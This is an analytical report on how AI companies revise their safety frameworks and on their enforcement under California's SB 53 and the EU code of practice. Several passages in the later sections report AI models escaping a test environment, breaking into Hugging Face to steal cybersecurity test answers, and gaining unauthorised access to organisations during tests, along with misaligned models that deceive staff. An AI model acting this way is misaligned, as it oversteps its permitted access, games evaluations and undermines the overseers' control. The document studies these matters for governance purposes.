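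Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions promised that if a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. Unlike Google and xAI, Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that companies can revise their frameworks openly.

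### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Google DeepMind's later version added a provision that lets the company justify a release by showing that it adds only marginally to the risk from competitors' models. Even before dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic had written that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if rivals lacked equivalent ones.

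Outsiders can only partly check these clauses. They can see whether a rival has released a model and can often read what the rival has published about its safeguards, but they cannot easily check a company's private estimate of how much risk its own model would add.

The clauses can also weaken protection gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company treats a 5% increase over the riskiest available model as marginal. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105, and the next company measures its 5% increase from 105. After 15 such releases, the risk has more than doubled, though no company has added more than 5%. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would prevent this if OpenAI measured from a fixed starting point and outsiders could check the measurement.

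### The July 2026 review

News reports in July 2026 described a review that found leading companies had weakened their safety commitments. The radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (KUNR, 2026) identifies the review as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

The index graded Anthropic's safety framework B-, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C- and xAI's D. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its commitments. They also objected to OpenAI's clause on competitors.

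The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, so its review is only partly independent of the 65-criteria study. None of the review's 37 indicators measures how much a framework has changed, and the finding about weakened promises draws on reviewers' comments. But anyone can check that finding by comparing published versions of a framework, and the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic support it. The institute does, though, credit Google DeepMind for extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of models.

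Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect the grades, which depend on opinion, more than the findings on whether a company deleted a promise. KUNR's description of companies that had "quietly backed away" is unfair to Anthropic, which explained its decision publicly. The review can't show that companies' conduct became less safe, because the institute can't verify their accounts of what they do.

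### Reasons for revising a promise

Companies defend their revisions in two main ways. They say they wrote the early frameworks before they knew what the models would be able to do or how to measure it, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. They also argue that restraint by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

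The first defence explains some changes but not others. If Google DeepMind had learned that a doubling of research speed was the wrong threshold, it could have corrected the number instead of deleting it. Uncertainty about AI also doesn't explain why the company stopped naming the councils that review its decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a more specific reason, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is believable because it criticises a policy he helped design, and it identifies a real fault in letting a company judge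 its own test results. But Anthropic could have dealt with that fault by giving the judgement to someone outside the company, instead of dropping the pause, which removed the constraint along with the pressure.

Kaplan's argument about rivals holds for some dangers. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, Anthropic's safeguards will not prevent much crime. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, because each company's precautions against that reduce the total risk even if its rivals are careless.

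Critics reply that a company isn't constrained by a promise it can revise as soon as the promise becomes expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not accept limits on returns. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, believes the prediction has come true.

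In one of her examples, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. The rule didn't prevent the release, but because it included a number, outsiders were able to spot the problem within days.

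Google's case was less clear. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run more tests and found the system safe. Outsiders could not check those tests. A similar dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerned whether the wording of OpenAI's framework was ambiguous.

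Gallagher's cases show that companies sometimes bend their rules to release a model, but not how often this happens, because a group that looks for broken promises will mostly report those.

Astra, by contrast, suggests that OpenAI's framework had some force, though OpenAI might have acted anyway. After reaching a threshold it had published 16 months earlier, the company slowed its model's development and accepted extra computing costs for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August, so it was changing its rules while deciding how they applied to its most dangerous model.

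A company can abandon its own safety framework whenever it is willing to accept the criticism, as critics point out. They go too far in calling the framework "no constraint", because the criticism harms the company, and harms it more when the promise is precise enough for outsiders to see that the company has abandoned it.

### Making revisions checkable

A company can let outsiders see how it revises its framework without giving up the freedom to revise it. The easiest improvement is to keep every dated version online, with a list of changes and a reason for each. Stelling and colleagues recommend such change logs because without them outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments. The reasons should be specific enough to test. An outsider could investigate "We deleted the 2x threshold because our measurements of research speed varied too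 much," but not "we simplified our language." Logs take little time to write and need not expose technical secrets, but they make it harder for a company to deny that it has changed a promise.

A notice period would better protect a promise that is about to constrain the company. The company could let stricter rules take effect immediately but wait, say, 90 days before loosening any, and judge each model by the rules in force when its training began. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI published its second framework right before releasing its o3 model. Under a 90-day rule, o3 would have had to meet the first version. The delay could do harm if a threshold turned out to be badly wrong, so the company would need a way to make urgent exceptions.

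*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the "predetermined change control plan", which the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews the plan. An AI company could similarly state, before it has a model waiting for release, what evidence would lead it to change a threshold in its safety framework.

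Companies could also be required to get an outside body's approval before weakening their frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy required its board to approve changes and to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both are part of Anthropic's own governance, and neither prevented the 2026 revision. An independent reviewer would be freer to object, but would need to see the test results behind the proposed change, so the company would have to share confidential information and move more slowly.

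Outside approval works only if the reviewer has a standard other than the company's own. Gallagher warns that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that the company complied. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to public companies. AI has no equivalent body, and companies still write most of the rules in their frameworks.

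## California's SB 53: published promises made enforceable

California lets AI companies write their own safety frameworks, but since 1 January 2026 the state has been able to seek fines from the largest companies for breaking theirs. The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the California Governor's Office described it as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation.

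### What the Act requires

The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under common control. Outsiders usually can't measure a model's training compute, so they may not know whether the Act covers its developer. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

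A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

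The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The Act sets almost no minimum standard for these approaches, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it consults outside assessors when it thinks they would be useful. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

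The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how a company manages them, or whether it follows its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for departing from it.

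Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

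| Evidence | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for material changes | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for each new model, including the role of outside evaluators | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | The Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services |
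| Employees' reports of dangers or violations | The Attorney General, a federal authority or people inside the company |
| Unredacted versions of published documents | The company, which must keep them for five years |

California's public records law does not apply to the internal-use summaries, incident reports or employees' reports. The state will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents and employees' reports every year from 2027.

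Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Unlike a later Illinois law, the Act requires no audit. It also gives no official a routine right to inspect a company's records. It therefore does more to penalize broken promises than to help outsiders detect them.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees can partly make up for the missing inspections, because they may know whether a test or review took place. The anonymous accounts of the Superalignment team's compute shortage are one example.

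Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or can investigate. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

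An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices a missing test has to rely on California's older whistleblower law. The new protections also don't cover leaks to journalists, such as those about the Superalignment team.

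### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after the Act took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at this level. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

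The dispute is about one row of a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, with no condition about autonomy. In the risk column beside it, OpenAI warned that such a model could defeat the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

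OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, begins by saying that the company was "activating the associated safeguards". It later acknowledges that OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

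OpenAI's reading has some support. The table matches each safeguard to a risk, and a safeguard against an autonomous model makes less sense for a model that can't act autonomously. The column heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines", though the entries beneath it use the word "require".

The critics' reading fits the text better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments it can use to show that a misaligned model is safe. That suggests the company should examine autonomy within its safeguards assessment, not use it as a reason to skip the assessment. In April 2025, long before the dispute, ailabwatch had read the rule much as the Midas Project did, but added "probably". Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group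 that sponsored SB 53, agreed with them.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its evidence about autonomy is thin. The company conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The results it published are mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it made progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

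OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not consider being unable to rule out autonomy enough reason to require misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI's actions are less disputed. For five months it had monitored its staff's use of Codex models, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not provide the protection needed for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

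### What the Attorney General would need to establish

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders could not see how many employees used the model, the full results behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy, or when the company noticed the ambiguity. Internal records could help settle when it noticed. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if drafts from 2025 showed that staff had always intended the autonomy condition, but the company would struggle to show good faith if emails revealed that staff had read the rule as the critics do until that reading threatened the launch date.

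A court might also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding under the Act. OpenAI did not publish a separate framework for complying with the law until 28 May. In February, however, OpenAI reportedly defended itself by arguing that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, not that the framework fell outside the Act.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose and change their own plans. A fine would matter little to OpenAI. Gallagher reports that the company is valued at $730 billion, and the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.00014% of that, though the Act doesn't specify how to count violations.

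OpenAI's position became harder to defend in July 2026, when two of its newer models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the models operated independently for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI had models with clear long-range autonomy. The incident is good evidence about the newer models, but it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

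It also exposed a gap in the law's reporting rules. An incident counts as critical if it involves one of the following:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

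No public account of the breach describes deaths or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the duty to report probably depended on the last category, which covers deception. Lawyers could argue over whether escaping a test environment counts as deception and whether the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour applies. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

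The state has since used its wider powers. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, links the subpoena to a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

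California argues in its lawsuit against OpenAI that missing safeguards led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The suit may bring internal safety records into court, but both articles concern the cybersecurity incidents, and the Attorney General has not announced a conclusion about the GPT-5.3-Codex release.

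### Whether legal liability leads to vaguer promises

A company has less reason to write a precise promise if it can be sued for breaking it. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that it will want to break a promise. If it does break it, outsiders can prove the breach 50% of the time when the wording is precise, but only 5% of the time when it is vague.

Before the law takes effect, a proven breach costs the company $4 million in lost trust. The expected cost is $400,000 for the precise promise and $40,000 for the vague one. If precise wording brings in $500,000 of extra business, the company chooses it. If the law then raises the cost of a proven breach to $10 million, mostly through legal fees and bad publicity, the expected costs rise to $1 million and $100,000, and the company does better with the vague promise.

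The same liability gives a company that keeps its commitments precisely worded a stronger reason to honour them. A legal minimum for what frameworks must promise would limit how far a company could escape liability by making its commitments vague, but SB 53 sets no such minimum for safeguards.

OpenAI's two frameworks offer some evidence about how companies have responded. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

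| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, now Tier 2 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" safeguards, not specified by tier |
| Critical cyber capability, now Tier 3 | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
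| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "will work with" them if it decides deeper testing is warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, among other severe harms |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |

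OpenAI's legal framework covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework, but commits the company to fewer specific responses. OpenAI kept the description of the most dangerous cyber capability almost word for word but left out the duty to halt development. The company describes the legal framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

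Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also split its promises between a Frontier Compliance Framework, published to satisfy the law, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would ensure companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. In February 2026, it openly dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development.

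This is good evidence that two leading companies put their more demanding promises outside the documents they wrote for the law, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 made their promises vaguer overall. Both companies kept their more detailed voluntary frameworks, OpenAI's new document also had to satisfy European rules, and Google and xAI had weakened some of their wording before the law took effect.

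A promise in a voluntary document may still carry some legal risk. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act also defines a framework by its contents, not its title, so the Attorney General could argue that a company's voluntary policy is part of its legal framework. A court might reject that argument if the company has clearly designated another document as its framework.

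### Carnegie's plan for "trust but verify"

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues on how to put the law into practice. Under its proposal, companies, which have much of the expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check their claims.

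The study treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's first design choices, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. It warns that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but could leave the public exposed if they wait. Applied to frameworks, this is an argument against fixing technical methods in law while researchers are still learning which ones work.

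Dean Ball, who advised on the study and now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 benefits from not being prescriptive because the technology changes so quickly. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but would give that job to an outside body rather than to the companies.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests a useful middle course: California could require a company to specify what triggers a safeguard, what the company must then do, and what evidence would show that the trigger does not apply. Under such a rule, OpenAI would still have chosen its own safeguards, but it would have had to state the autonomy condition and how it would test for it. The Act doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to set such requirements, so California might need to amend it.

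The study also recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate AI systems, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two would address the weakest part of "trust but verify", because officials currently receive mostly company-written summaries. Michael Chen, one of the authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those summaries. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.

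### Why companies accepted or resisted the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company said frontier developers should be transparent about catastrophic risks, and praised SB 53 for leaving them flexibility and sparing smaller firms. Anthropic also had relatively little to change, since it already published a safety framework and test results. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill (California Legislature, 2025).

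Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In an August 2025 open letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued for harmonising state rules with federal and European ones. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing a federal framework based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal is consistent with its earlier objection to separate state rules, and by then OpenAI already had to comply with California's.

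SB 53 requires little extra time or disclosure from a company that already publishes a framework. The company can release a model without waiting for official approval, and it can redact sensitive details. It mainly loses the freedom to ignore the framework it publishes under the law, along with some deniability, because the Attorney General can seek records that outsiders never see.

Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.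 That office could matter more than the larger fines if it develops the expertise to question what companies submit.

Federal law could override both states' laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a national law on those terms could make the promises developers publish in California voluntary again.

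## The EU's code of practice: an optional way to meet a legal duty

Unlike California, which enforces the promises that companies choose to publish, the European Union sets legal duties and lets companies choose how to show that they comply. They can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (the EU's executive body) published in July 2025, or use their own methods.

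The duties come from the EU's AI Act and apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these companies must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

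The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### What the safety chapter makes checkable

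The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires more of a safety framework than SB 53 does. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. Each revision of the framework needs a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why, much like the logs that Stelling and colleagues recommended. But the company still picks the levels, and many of its duties are defined by words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so how demanding they are depends largely on how strictly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, interprets those words.

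The signatory must also write a Model Report before it releases a model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgement, and how the model performed in safety tests. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

The samples let officials check the company's scoring, but five are likely to reveal only common errors. If the company had scored one response in five wrongly, five samples would include at least one error about 67% of the time, compared with about 10% if it had scored one in fifty wrongly.

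Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model. They may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one that already qualifies as a safe reference. This exception is of little use for a new frontier model, because it applies only if the model does not score materially higher than the reference model on tests of relevant capabilities.

A company may also go without outside testing if it searches early and fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. This matches the four-week search proposed earlier by interface, a technology-policy think tank. After a failed search, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it can still release the model. This exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. The company must use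 its Model Report to justify relying on either exception, so the AI Office can at least challenge an inadequate search.

Deadlines for incident reports run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much more easily than any of California's definitions of a critical incident.

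### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| Evidence | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text within five business days of the company's approval | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full report by the release date, with redactions only for national security | A summary, under the same condition |
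| Outside evaluations | Available reports, subject to confidentiality, or the reason there are none | No required publication, though evaluators may publish |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing required |
| Records of tests and key risk decisions | Copies on request | Nothing required |
| Training content | The published summary, and further documents on request | A summary, required by the Act itself |

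The AI Office can give a company up to 15 more business days to deliver the full Model Report if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The Code requires companies to notify the Office but not to get its approval, so a model can go on sale before any official has read about it.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the public summaries a significant improvement on current practice, because several companies had published no framework. But companies can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Mistral signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that it still had not published a safety framework. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office, or it may have no model advanced enough to need one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

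Nobody outside the Commission would notice a late Model Report, but outsiders can more easily spot a breach when the law requires publication. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports, for example, that several major developers appeared slow to publish adequate summaries of their training content.

### Confidential disclosure as an answer to secrecy

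Because companies send their evidence to a regulator instead of publishing it, the Code can require information they would never show their rivals. A Model Report must describe, in broad terms, the techniques a company intends to use to develop its model over the next six months. It may also have to summarise a new design that makes training much more efficient. Confidentiality reduces the harm from disclosing secrets, but it doesn't restore the company's deniability, because the regulator still holds the evidence.

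EU law requires the AI Office to keep this material confidential. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) adds rules for when the Commission examines a model itself, which can include access to the model's weights and source code. Any outside experts it appoints must protect trade secrets, and the Commission must consider whether they had a contract with the company or another provider in the previous 12 months. The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of the examiners' activity, which keeps the company from learning how the Commission tests its models.

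If the Commission finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it may publish material that a company considers secret, but it must first give the company a chance to object.

The public has to trust that someone competent reads the reports. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the AI Office has 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the teams implementing the Act. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

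### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the safety chapter's reach, because many of the smaller companies probably have no model that the chapter covers. The Commission's statement that most of the relevant companies have signed is more informative, though it does not name them all.

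Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions overreached and other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. It must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

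Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had still not signed a year later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, are also missing from the list of signatories.

### What signing offered and what refusing cost

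The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust than if they proved compliance in other ways. It said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code, so they would know in advance what officials would look for. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

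A company that refuses to sign the code keeps more flexibility, but has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the Act. That probably means more legal work and more questions from the office. No public evidence shows how much extra work Meta has done, or that its refusal has led to a fine or a delayed release in Europe.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the powers its officials have had since 2 August 2026. They can demand information and access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined €600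 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its powers if these fall short. So far it has used the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models may pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. A spokesman said the questions were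 mostly about safety and copyright (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, have received the most attention. After the Hugging Face breach and a similar incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that requests had covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

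Formal proceedings, which could lead to fines, may open in December 2026 or January 2027. But in the latest public account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has announced no fine, compulsory model test or recall under these powers.

The two cases may also test how far the Code reaches. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Code's safety chapter covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. If the Act does not cover such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic may have promised more than it requires, and the Commission could not fine them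 for breaking the extra commitments. That would partly support Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the law.

### How much the law contributed

A company has the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the code of practice, so it is choosing between two ways of meeting them. With a purely voluntary code, it would be choosing whether to be checked at all.

Suppose, in invented units, that following the Code costs a company 5 and earns it goodwill worth 2. Without the Act, the company refuses to sign because signing would leave it 3 worse off. If the Act applies and proving compliance another way would cost 6, the company signs because doing so saves it 3. A company for which the Code costs 9 would lose 7 by signing, so it would rather use its own method at a cost of 6. But if companies expect weak enforcement, the cost of using their own methods might fall from 6 to 1, and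 then neither company would sign.

The pattern of signing fits this account. The Commission mainly offers signatories legal certainty and simpler compliance, which would be almost useless without a law to comply with. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause development, but it remains a signatory to the code.

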